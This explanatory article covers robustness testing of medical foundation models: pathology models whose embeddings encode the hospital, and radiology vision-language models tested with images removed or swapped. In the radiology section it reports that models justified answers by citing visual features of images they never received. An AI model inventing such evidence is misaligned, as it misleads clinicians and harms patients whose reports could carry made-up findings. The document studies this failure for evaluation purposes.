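# Robustness testing of medical foundation models before clinical use

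## Medical foundation models and what robustness means

Medical foundation models are large AI models trained on broad collections of text, images or patient records. Companies and hospitals use them for many health care tasks, such as reading scans, grading tissue samples, predicting illness and answering questions from clinicians and patients. Robustness testing checks whether a model keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions of use change. The change may be as small as a reworded question or as large as a move to a new hospital with older patients and a different make of scanner.

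Earlier medical AI systems showed why such tests are needed. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) describes several failures. One system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital routines, almost regardless of the X-ray. A pneumonia detector performed poorly on chest X-rays from other sites. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin influenced a system for recognising melanoma. Accuracy measured at the hospital where a model was developed can miss all of these faults, because the misleading cue and the disease tend to occur together there.

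### One model, many tasks

Each of those systems did one job. Their developers gathered images, paid experts to label them and trained a model to produce the label from the image. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), a well-known example, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns one of a few fixed results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018, a decision that, according to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, opened the way for autonomous AI in US eye care.

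A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of uses. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of over 150 studies, takes this definition from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Training usually needs no expert labels, because developers can create training tasks from the data itself. They hide patches of an image for the model to fill in, or mix up scans and reports for the model to match. Through this training, the model learns to represent an image, a text or a patient record as a list of numbers called an embedding.

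Developers then adapt the model to a specific task. They can train a simple classifier on the model's embeddings of a small set of labelled scans, retrain the whole model, or write an instruction (a prompt) without any further training. Sharing one model saves a great deal of labelling, but a flaw in its embeddings can pass into every tool that developers build on it.

The models come in four main forms:

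- **Text.** Large language models read and write prose. Developers commonly take a general model, continue its training on medical text and then tune it on examples of good answers. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, cite Me-LLaMA, which grew out of the open LLaMA models in this way.
- **Image with text.** A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. MedGemma is one, and Hulu-Med adds video.
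- **Tissue images.** Pathology models turn digitised slides into embeddings. Older tools for slides answered one narrow question, such as whether a sample of gut showed coeliac disease, and *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* notes that each new diagnosis meant new labels and retraining.
- **Patient records.** These models learn from the sequence of diagnoses, drugs and test results in a record and estimate what may come next.

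Not all foundation models generate text or images. A classifier built on tissue embeddings, for example, picks from a fixed list, so a tester can mark each answer right or wrong. A model that drafts radiology reports can describe the lungs correctly but get the heart wrong and omit a fracture, so someone has to decide what counts as a correct output before measuring robustness.

### Three routes to a patient

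Some foundation models arrive inside an authorised medical device. Aidoc announced FDA clearance for a tool that flags likely rib fractures, built on its CARE1 foundation model. Boyle (2026) reported in *FDA clears 11 Aidoc AI triage indications* that Aidoc's model had 14 cleared uses by January 2026, which together let emergency departments prioritise abdominal CT scans by urgency. Products like these use a broad model but are permitted only narrow outputs. However, MedTech Dive found that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, though consumer tools were multiplying.

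A hospital can also adopt software that never goes through device review, because American rules exclude some programs that support clinical decisions. One condition for exclusion, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it. For excluded software, the hospital has to rely on the vendor's claims and any checks it runs itself.

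The remaining route is the consumer product, typically a chatbot on a phone, where no clinician reviews the answer before someone acts on it. General products already come close to work that medical devices do. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested commercial general-purpose models on retinal images, the task LumineticsCore performs, without adapting them to it. The study did not assess the other requirements for an autonomous device, such as a quality management system. It also warned that its results probably overestimated performance in clinics, where less expert staff may take the pictures.

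The same model can reach patients by all three routes, with extensive test evidence for one route and none for another.

### Robustness, accuracy, fairness and security

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs, patients or setting differ from those it was developed on. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, describe it as the consistency of a model's predictions under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. A perturbation is a smaller, deliberate change that a tester makes to one input in a controlled way, such as adding a typing error or a slight blur, to see whether the output changes when it should not.

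Accuracy is the share of answers that are right on one particular set of cases, and it may not hold on another set. Fairness concerns whether a model serves different groups equally well. A model that is right for 95% of men and 65% of women at every hospital and in every year is robust across places and dates but still unfair. Security concerns people who tamper with a system, steal its data or shut it down. A hospital may protect its records perfectly and still have a model that fails on images from a new scanner.

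*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorted 274 studies and found that researchers used "robustness" to mean eight different things, including resistance to missing data and to deliberate attack. It also points out that testing a model on a minority group measures both its robustness and its fairness. For planning, it hardly matters what the test is called as long as someone runs it.

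Consistent answers alone don't make a model useful. A program that answers "no pneumonia" to every chest X-ray will give the same answer if the image is blurred, the scanner changes or the request is reworded. If 10 patients in 100 have pneumonia, the program is right 90% of the time but misses all ten. If the number rises to 30 in a bad winter, its accuracy falls to 70%, even though its answers haven't changed. A sound test therefore includes changes that should alter the output, such as replacing a healthy patient's scan with a sick patient's, as well as changes that should not.

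### Kinds of change

Distribution shift can be natural or adversarial. Natural shift is unintended, as when the symptoms of a disease change or a clinic opens in a younger district. Adversarial shift occurs when someone alters data to make the model fail or misbehave. Xian and colleagues observe that the distinction has become less clear, since accidentally cropping an image or losing a line of text can disrupt a model much as an attack would.

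Researchers' views on how seriously to take adversarial attacks have changed. Balendran and colleagues regarded adversarial examples as something developers make in the laboratory and real clinics do not encounter. Their database search ended in March 2023, and the attacks they found mostly targeted image classifiers, where an attacker has to alter the pixels of a scan. A language model that reads letters, web pages and messages is easier to attack, because anyone who can write a document can try to influence it.

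Testers choose their test cases in two ways. A threat-based test searches for failures among all inputs within a set mathematical distance of the original, such as every text that differs from it by a few letters. This method is systematic and can support statistical guarantees, but the distance is a poor guide to clinical meaning. Two edits turn "hypertension" into "hypotension", the opposite condition, while "short of breath" and "can't get enough air" differ in most of their letters but describe the same complaint. A priority-based test tries the changes and errors that staff expect to see in a particular task. Xian and colleagues favour this approach but acknowledge that the two overlap.

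*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that only 11 of 33 studies of language models used clinically plausible test inputs, meaning inputs that could arise in ordinary care. The other studies can still be useful, because the reviewers classed deliberate attacks as implausible by definition, and a hospital worried about sabotage needs those tests. But a low failure rate under attack is weak evidence that a model will cope with a tired doctor's incomplete notes.

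Testers also choose whether to measure a model's average or worst-case performance. Suppose a tester words one patient's question in ten ways and the model answers nine correctly. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case result is a failure, because a patient who happens to use the tenth wording gets the wrong answer.

Xian and colleagues list many narrower varieties of robustness. Five of them recur across clinical uses:

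| Variety | What changes | What a test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Group | The patients: age, ethnicity, income, other illnesses | Performance in the best-served and worst-served groups |
| Instance | One case, in ways that leave the right answer alone | Answers to the same case before and after the change |
| Longitudinal | The date, and with it treatments, habits and diseases | Performance on recent patients and on those from the training years |
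| Vendor | The make of scanner or instrument, or the way staff use it | Performance on data from different makers |
| Knowledge | The medical facts and relations on which the model draws | Answers with sound facts and with false, missing or outdated ones |

In practice, these changes occur together. A second hospital has different patients, scanners and writing habits, so a fall in performance there shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. A controlled perturbation isolates one cause but only imitates the real change. For example, adding noise to a scan with software does not reproduce the effects of an old scanner. Good evidence therefore combines tests at other hospitals with controlled perturbations. The most common evidence that Xian and colleagues found for over 50 models was similar scores on several datasets. Such scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because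 the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown.

### Three measures

Performance drop is the simplest measure of robustness. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 cases correctly, then only 88 after a tester rewords them without changing their medical content. The drop is 2 percentage points, which seems harmless.

The flip rate looks at the same cases one by one. It is the share of cases in which the answer changes after a perturbation that should not change it. Behind the 2-point drop, 7 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right:

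| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **Wrong before** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

So 12 answers in 100 flipped, though the number of correct answers fell by only two, because seven patients lost a correct answer and five gained one. For about one patient in eight, the answer depended on the phrasing or on chance. A split of 7 to 5 could easily be luck, so these figures do not show that rewording makes the model worse on average.

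When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can change from one wrong answer to another. The five cases in the table that stayed wrong might include such changes, in which case the flip rate could be as high as 17%. Generative models can also give different answers to an identical question. Chang and colleagues distinguish reliability, the consistency of outputs, from robustness, which concerns performance under change. To separate the two, a tester has to ask each question several times without altering it, count the flips, and attribute only the excess over that baseline to the rewording.

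Worst-group performance is a model's performance in the patient group, site or device type where it does worst. If a model is right for 95% of 900 patients at one hospital and 65% of 100 patients at another, its average accuracy is 92%. The second hospital supplies a tenth of the patients but 35 of the 80 errors. If it supplied half of the patients, the average would fall to 80% with no change in the model.

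This measure is uncertain for small groups. With 100 patients, an observed 65% has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 74%. For the hospital with 900 patients, the interval is about 93% to 96%. The groups on which a model is most likely to do badly are often those with the fewest cases, so a tester who wants a precise estimate for them has to deliberately collect more of their data. Some groups aren't labeled in the data, so a table of averages by age or sex won't reveal them.

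### Why foundation models are harder to test

All three measures suit a single-task model well. The tester of a retinal screening tool, for example, knows the inputs, the possible outputs and the version under test. With a foundation model, each of these is uncertain.

Medical foundation models can receive open-ended inputs. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, which the agency's page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper acknowledges that for such devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing on a representative sample (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). For example, if a tool drafts reports from MRI scans, four scanner makers, six body regions and four age bands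 give 96 combinations. Testing 100 scans for each takes 9,600 runs, and trying five phrasings of the request raises the total to 48,000. That total excludes follow-up questions, where each answer shapes the next exchange.

Models that perform more tasks also need more testing. *Legal Frameworks for Governing Generalist and Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* describes systems that switch among classifying an image, outlining a tumour and writing the report. MedVersa, for example, uses a language model to direct a range of imaging tasks. Good results on one task are weak evidence about another, since each task has its own errors and its own standard for a correct answer. When such a system also carries out several steps in a row, an early mistake can cause errors in all the later steps, even if each component passed its own test.

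The model's behaviour also depends on the rest of the product. Many products retrieve documents, such as treatment guidelines, and give them to the model with the user's question. Changing those documents, or the standing instructions that a developer writes into the product, may change the advice even though the model stays the same. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails (filters that block unwanted requests or answers) and even the user interface among the parts through which a device can change over time. Two hospitals that license the same model but write different instructions for it have different systems for testing purposes.

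Finally, medical product manufacturers often get their foundation models from another company. That supplier may update the model on its own schedule, and the manufacturer may see little of what changed. Earlier test results then describe a version that is no longer in use. Mondaq suggests that contracts may need to cover notice of changes, control over versions and access to the information needed for validation. Without such terms, a manufacturer may learn of an update only when its product's answers change.

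## Pathology models that pick up the hospital as well as the disease

In pathology, the study of disease in tissue samples, a foundation model can learn visual traces of the laboratory that prepared a sample as well as signs of disease. *HERO* (2026) points out that if the model's embeddings contain these traces, changing the scanner or stain can alter the predictions of any tool built on them, even though the tissue is the same.

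### From tissue to embedding

Laboratory staff fix a tissue sample in formalin to stop it decaying, embed it in wax and cut it into very thin sections. They then stain the sections, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. For decades pathologists examined these sections only under a microscope. According to *Pathology Foundation Models* (Ochi, Komura and Ishikawa, 2024), this changed in the 1990s, when scanners made it possible to photograph a whole specimen at a microscope's resolution.

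A slide image is too large for a model to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles, often 224 pixels square. The foundation model turns each tile into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. For Virchow2, one of the most widely tested pathology models, the list can have 2,560 numbers. A smaller model, the aggregator, combines the embeddings of all the tiles into one answer for the slide, such as "tumour present". According to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, developers often leave the foundation model unchanged and train only the aggregator on labelled slides.

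Laboratories prepare slides with different dyes and timings, and scanners from different makers record the same slide in different colours. These differences have nothing to do with the patient, but a foundation model picks them up because a laboratory's tint recurs in thousands of its training images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that training without labels rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in its images.

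In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) took lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals, some containing breast cancer that had spread, and used an algorithm to group them by their embeddings from the model Phikon-v2. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups matched the hospitals at 0.46 and the presence of cancer at 0.00. Embeddings from the three hospitals that used the same make of scanner overlapped, while those from each of the other two, which used other scanners, stayed separate. This suggests that the scanner accounts for much of the difference between hospitals, although five hospitals are too few to separate its effect from that of the stain.

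### How a stain becomes a wrong diagnosis

Suppose hospital A is a cancer centre and hospital B runs a screening programme. A developer collects 1,000 slides from each, and 900 of the slides from A show cancer, compared with 100 from B. A's laboratory stains its slides slightly darker, and the embeddings capture this difference along with the shapes of the cells. A classifier trained on the embeddings uses whatever separates the labels, whether or not it is medically relevant. Labelling every darker slide as cancer and every lighter one as cancer-free would be correct for 1,800 of the 2,000 slides.

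If the developer tests the classifier on more slides from A and B, that rule scores 90% again, even though it misses every cancer at B and raises a false alarm for every cancer-free patient at A. If B later becomes a referral centre and half of its slides show cancer, accuracy there falls from 90% to 50%. At a third hospital, the classifier's answer depends on whether the slides' staining looks more like A's or B's.

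A real classifier would draw on both signs of disease and the hospital's stain, so the stain would usually change the result in only some cases, though these may include easy ones. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

### The robustness index

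To measure how strongly embeddings reflect the hospital, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, assembled 2,000 tiles from a public American collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The tiles covered five cancer types and five centres. For each tile, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. They then counted how many neighbours shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. The robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

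Rₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here *i* runs over all the tiles and *j* over the *k* nearest neighbours of tile *i*. The cancer type is *y*, the centre is *c*, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An index above one means biology shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does.

A toy set of two tiles with five neighbours each shows the calculation:

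| Tile | Its five nearest neighbours | Same tissue | Same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | tumour A, tumour A, normal A, normal A, tumour B | 3 | 4 |
| Normal, hospital B | normal B, normal B, normal B, tumour B, normal A | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | 7 | 8 |

The index is 7 ÷ 8, or about 0.88, so the hospital has slightly more influence than the tissue.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models, and only Virchow2 scored above one, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. EXAONEPath, Prov-GigaPath, Hibou-B and H-optimus-0 also scored below one. Phikon-v2 was meant to improve on Phikon but was less robust by this measure.

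Even 1.2 is a modest score. If five centres were equally represented and the centre had no effect on the model's output, about a fifth of each tile's neighbours would come from the same centre by chance. If the model also separated the cancer types perfectly, its index would be about 5.

### PathoROB and the attempts at correction

The same group joined researchers in Berlin and Munich to build a larger benchmark, PathoROB. The benchmark has four datasets from three public sources, with around 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues circulated the work in 2025, and it appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

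PathoROB also changes the index. In the original ratio, a neighbour that shares both the tissue type and the hospital counts in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the result towards one. The new index leaves out such neighbours. It counts neighbours with the same tissue from another hospital and neighbours with different tissue from the same hospital, then divides the first count by the sum of the two. The toy set has two of the first kind and three of the second, so its score is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.40. Scores now run from 0 to 1, and the hospital dominates below 0.5. A score of 0.93 therefore means something very different on PathoROB than in the 2025 paper.

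All 20 models that BIFOLD tested had robustness deficits. BIFOLD reports that a simple classifier could identify a tile's hospital from its embedding with 88–98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, and a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. Larger models with more varied training data did best, as did models trained on images together with text.

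Other groups have since recomputed the index on PathoROB's data and obtained similar figures. On its lymph node dataset, Camelyon, Filiot and colleagues report 0.80 for Virchow2 and 0.02 for Phikon-v2, while Grisi and colleagues report 0.81 and 0.02. However, the index depends heavily on the dataset. UNI2-h scored 0.92 on the oesophageal cancer tiles but only 0.54 on Camelyon, so a single average is a poor guide to a model's robustness on a particular tissue and group of hospitals.

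Grisi and colleagues also found a weakness in the index itself. On Camelyon, most tiles had no neighbours of either informative kind among their closest 11, and the index silently leaves such tiles out. This excluded between 54% and 90% of tiles, depending on the model, so the models were scored on different sets of tiles. The researchers propose an alternative measure that compares distances and scores every tile. It ranked the models in a similar order, but it also revealed tiles on which the hospital had more influence than the disease in every model, including the best.

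The PathoROB team tried two corrections that do not change the foundation model. Stain normalisation recolours the images to a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings to reduce differences between hospitals. According to PANDA-PLUS-Bench, even using both did not eliminate the performance drops across hospitals. BIFOLD describes the reduction in risk as substantial but incomplete.

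Retraining the foundation model itself has since produced larger gains. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, and its Camelyon tiles now grouped by cancer instead of by hospital, even though the fine-tuning had included none of the five hospitals. Average scores on 63 slide-level tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6. But the older Phikon reached only 0.24 on Camelyon, so the method does not make every model robust. The researchers work mainly at Waiv, which released two of the fine-tuned models.

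*Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its models are the most robust of those it compared. Aignostics, the company behind Atlas 2, has a commercial interest in that result and also helped create the PathoROB benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### The same tissue under other stains and scanners

PathoROB compares patients from different hospitals, so stain, scanner and patient all change together. The PLISM dataset keeps the tissue the same. It contains 46 types of human tissue, stained under 13 H&E conditions and scanned on seven machines, giving 91 slide images. Filiot, Dop and colleagues, in *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, aligned these images and cut each into 16,278 tiles at matching positions.

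Their main test is a search. The tester takes a tile from one slide and looks for its twin, the tile from the same position on another slide, among all the tiles of both. The model passes if the twin is among the ten with the most similar embeddings. These are the median pass rates over pairs of slides:

| Model | Only the scanner differs | Only the stain differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
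| H0-mini | 86% | 32% | 18% |
| H-optimus-0 | 74% | 33% | 17% |
| Virchow2 | 61% | 31% | 16% |
| CONCH | 75% | 24% | 16% |
| UNI2-h | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 6% | 3% | 0.3% |

The paper introduces H0-mini, a small model with 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. H-optimus-0 has over a billion. The researchers made H0-mini by distillation, which means they trained it to reproduce the larger model's outputs. H0-mini clearly outperformed H-optimus-0 when the scanner changed. When the stain changed, H-optimus-0 was a point ahead. When both changed, H0-mini led by a point, a tiny margin given how widely results varied between slide pairs. Every model found a change of stain harder to handle than a change of scanner. The researchers suggest that this is partly because staining can affect the visible structure of the tissue, whereas scanning mostly shifts its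 colours.

A simpler measure, the average similarity between twin tiles, can mislead. PLIP, an older model, scored 0.92 out of 1 across scanners, level with H0-mini, but matched a tile to its twin only 5% of the time, apparently because its embeddings of different tiles were also very similar.

The paper then checked whether stable embeddings led to stable predictions. For several hundred breast tumours, the team had sections with different stains or scans from different machines, and trained simple classifiers to predict features that guide treatment. For detecting an inherited BRCA mutation at one French hospital, agreement between predictions for the same tumour was 0.92 with H0-mini and 0.42 with H-optimus-0, where 1 is perfect. Yet the two models separated carriers from non-carriers almost equally well, at 0.69 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so an accuracy figure alone would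 have hidden most of the difference. For oestrogen receptor status at the same hospital, a much easier task, agreement was 0.97 with both models.

The developers of H0-mini ran these tests themselves, and hold shares in the companies that made it. In a later re-run, *DistillPath*, Kaspar (2026) used half as many tiles per slide and still found H0-mini the strongest on a combined PLISM score. On PathoROB, however, H0-mini scored 0.81 in the fine-tuning study before any adjustment, about the same as its teacher and behind Virchow2 and GenBio-PathFM.

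### When the hospital signal does harm

A model can encode which hospital a tile came from and still detect the tumour. Grisi and colleagues tested how well each Camelyon tile's nearest neighbours predicted its tissue and its hospital. The last column below gives the share of tiles that are at least as close to different tissue from the same hospital as to the same tissue from another hospital. DINOv2-B, trained on everyday photographs, is included for comparison.

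| Model | Tumour or normal, accuracy | Hospital, accuracy | PathoROB index | Tiles dominated by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 99% | 96% | 0.81 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97% | 95% | 0.66 | 23% |
| UNI | 98% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97% | 100% | 0.01 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B | 92% | 91% | 0.56 | 35% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, although the hospital dominates Hibou-L's representation of almost every tile. Hibou-L still classifies tumour tiles correctly because their closest neighbours are nearly all tumour tiles from the same hospital. Encoding the hospital therefore has little effect on accuracy as long as the reference set includes tumour and non-tumour tissue from every hospital. A tile from a new hospital would have no such neighbours, and this test cannot show how the model would classify it.

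The table also shows a problem with choosing a model by its index. DINOv2-B has a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models but recognises tumours less well than all of them.

Harm becomes likely when hospital and disease are correlated in the training data, as in the example of hospitals A and B. Grisi and colleagues report that models with a better margin on their distance measure lost less accuracy when classifiers could use the hospital as a shortcut. The models also differ in size and training data, which could explain this association, but it fits the proposed mechanism.

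When a tile's neighbours voted for the wrong cancer type, De Jong and colleagues checked which centre those neighbours came from. By chance, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This shows that the centre influences the vote, but not how many errors it causes, because in embeddings grouped by centre, the neighbours that vote correctly also come mostly from the same centre as the tile.

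More worryingly, Phikon-v2 classified the cancer type correctly in 83% of tiles, compared with 75% for the more robust UNI2-h. The training and test tiles came from the same five centres, so some of that accuracy may depend on recognising the centre and might disappear at a new one.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can cleanly remove a hospital's influence after a model has learned it, which weakens the case that a good model should capture every real difference between images. Hospitals treat different patients, so the part of an embedding that identifies a cancer centre may also carry information about how ill its patients are, and erasing the hospital's identity could damage that information. The fine-tuning results are more encouraging than this argument would lead one to expect, but average benchmark scores could hide a loss for a rare disease that only a few hospitals treat.

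### Tests for a pathology tool

The most direct test uses slides from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. Shuffling all the slides and setting a fifth aside does not achieve this, because the same laboratories then appear in both the training and test sets. Every slide from the held-out hospital has to stay out of training, including the training of the aggregator. The developer should repeat the test with several hospitals and report each result, since an average can hide poor performance at one of them. Ideally, the foundation model's training data should exclude these hospitals too. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA, ranked first on PathoROB's TCGA tiles by Grisi and colleagues' measure but seventh on Camelyon, and the overlap with its training data may explain part of the gap.

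A tester can measure how much the shortcut reduces accuracy by creating it on purpose. The tester trains several classifiers on slides from two hospitals, starting with an even mix of diseases and making the mix more uneven each time, then compares their accuracy on the same balanced test set. PathoROB provides 94 sets of two tissue classes and two centres that suit this design.

Scanning the same glass slides on several machines isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue and stain stay the same. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of this kind in which models ranked patients about equally well on every scanner, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, shifted. If a tool flags slides that score above 0.5 and a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the ranking is unchanged,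 but a cancer that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.4 and goes unflagged. Testers can detect this by measuring the flip rate, the share of slides whose result changes between scanners, at the tool's actual threshold. Repeating the scan on the original machine shows how many results flip even without a change of scanner.

Stain tests are harder to interpret. Staff normally stain neighbouring sections of the same block in different ways, but those sections contain slightly different cells, so some differences in a model's output reflect real differences in the tissue. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, avoid this by shifting the colours of existing images in software towards staining conditions they measured. This isolates colour but leaves out the laboratory's other effects on the slide.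 *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, which tested seven models on real slides of soft tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness in several of them, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

All of these tests should be run on the finished tool. Most published scores are for single tiles, and HERO notes that tests of whole slides across institutions are still missing. A finished tool can be more robust than its foundation model would suggest. In the preprint of *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, one slide-level model ranked in the top three for both accuracy and stain robustness although it used CTransPath, one of the less robust foundation models. Its aggregator may have learned to compensate. The preprint also reports that the same staining protocol can look different on different scanners, so each laboratory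 has to test its own combination of protocol and scanner.

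## Models that draft radiology reports

Some vision-language models take an X-ray, CT or MRI scan and draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. Any sentence in the draft can be wrong, and the draft can read well even when the model made little use of the scan.

### From scan to draft

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. An image encoder turns the scan into embeddings, and a small connecting network converts these into units that a language model can process alongside words. The language model receives these units with the request and sometimes with the patient's age, symptoms or earlier report. It then writes the draft one word or part of a word at a time, basing each one on the image, the request and the text so far.

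Because the model relies partly on the text it has already written, one error can lead to several. Medical reports usually describe the abnormalities first and end with a diagnosis, so a model can infer the later text from the earlier text alone, according to *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026). If a draft wrongly begins with a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the model may then describe the partly collapsed lung that often accompanies one and add a matching conclusion, producing three wrong statements that are consistent with each other.

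Errors in a fluent report are harder to notice because the model states incorrect findings as confidently as correct ones, so a radiologist cannot tell from the wording which sentences to doubt. Omissions are even harder to catch. If the report leaves out a fracture, it contains no suspect sentence to check, and the radiologist has to return to the scan to find the fracture.

Each likely cause of failure calls for its own test:

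| What changes | How to test it | What the draft should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner maker or hospital | Keep all scans from one maker or hospital out of training | Report findings as accurately as before |
| Motion, noise or exposure | Distort images in graded steps, or compare a poor scan with its retake | Keep the same findings, then warn when the image becomes unreadable |
| Cropping | Cut off part of the scan | Make no claim about the missing part |
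| Wrong patient or body part | Swap the image and keep the request | Describe the new image, or decline |
| Earlier scan missing | Remove it from the input | Make no comparison with it |
| Side of the body | Ask about the left and the right separately | Confirm only the affected side |
| Wording of the request | Rephrase it, or add typing errors | Keep the same findings |

Radiologists routinely compare a scan with the previous one. A model trained on their reports can therefore write "unchanged since the last examination" even when it has not been given an earlier scan.

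### Right answers without the image

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses a scan is to test it without the scan. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six general-purpose models this way, using multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, that combine a short case description with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on the NEJM questions, but only from 87% to 83% on the JAMA ones. A good doctor could probably answer many of these questions from the description alone, so this result by itself doesn't show that anything is wrong with the models.

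The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing among the options would score 20%.

| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 38% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 37% | 33% |
| OpenAI o3 | 62% | 38% | 31% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 59% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 3% | 1% |

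GPT-5 answered about 66 of the 175 questions (38%) correctly without the image, when guessing would give 35 (20%). Much of this advantage seems to have come from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, the chance level. The questions are also public, so the models may have memorised some answers during training.

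A correct answer without the image therefore shows that some of the model's score comes from clues in the test that a new patient's scan won't provide. It does not show that the model ignores images when it has them, and subtracting 38 from 66 would not give the share of questions that GPT-5 answered by using the image. Gu and colleagues found that models justified correct answers with visual features of images they had never received. This should worry hospitals more, because a drafting tool could put such a feature in a patient's report.

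Swapping the image is a stronger test than removing it, because the model still receives an image. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. That interpretation seems too harsh, since a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. They acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

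A later audit, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), separates these explanations better. The researchers tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the questions about whether a finding is present, they made two swaps, replacing each X-ray with another patient's that had the same correct answer and with one that had the opposite answer. A perfect model would keep all of its answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second.

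| System | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers kept, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 69% | 78% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 74% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58% | 76% | 54% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 47% | 86% | 15% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about as often when it should have kept them as when it should have changed them. The first three models did use the X-ray, but when the evidence reversed, they failed to change about half of the answers that had been correct. On 452 questions in which the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B-text scored 92% without the X-rays, higher than Gemma-4-26B. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared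 with 50% to 73% for the systems.

Some of the models' correct answers did not depend on the part of the X-ray that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. The models' stated confidence did not help identify these answers, because it was no higher when a correct answer did depend on that part.

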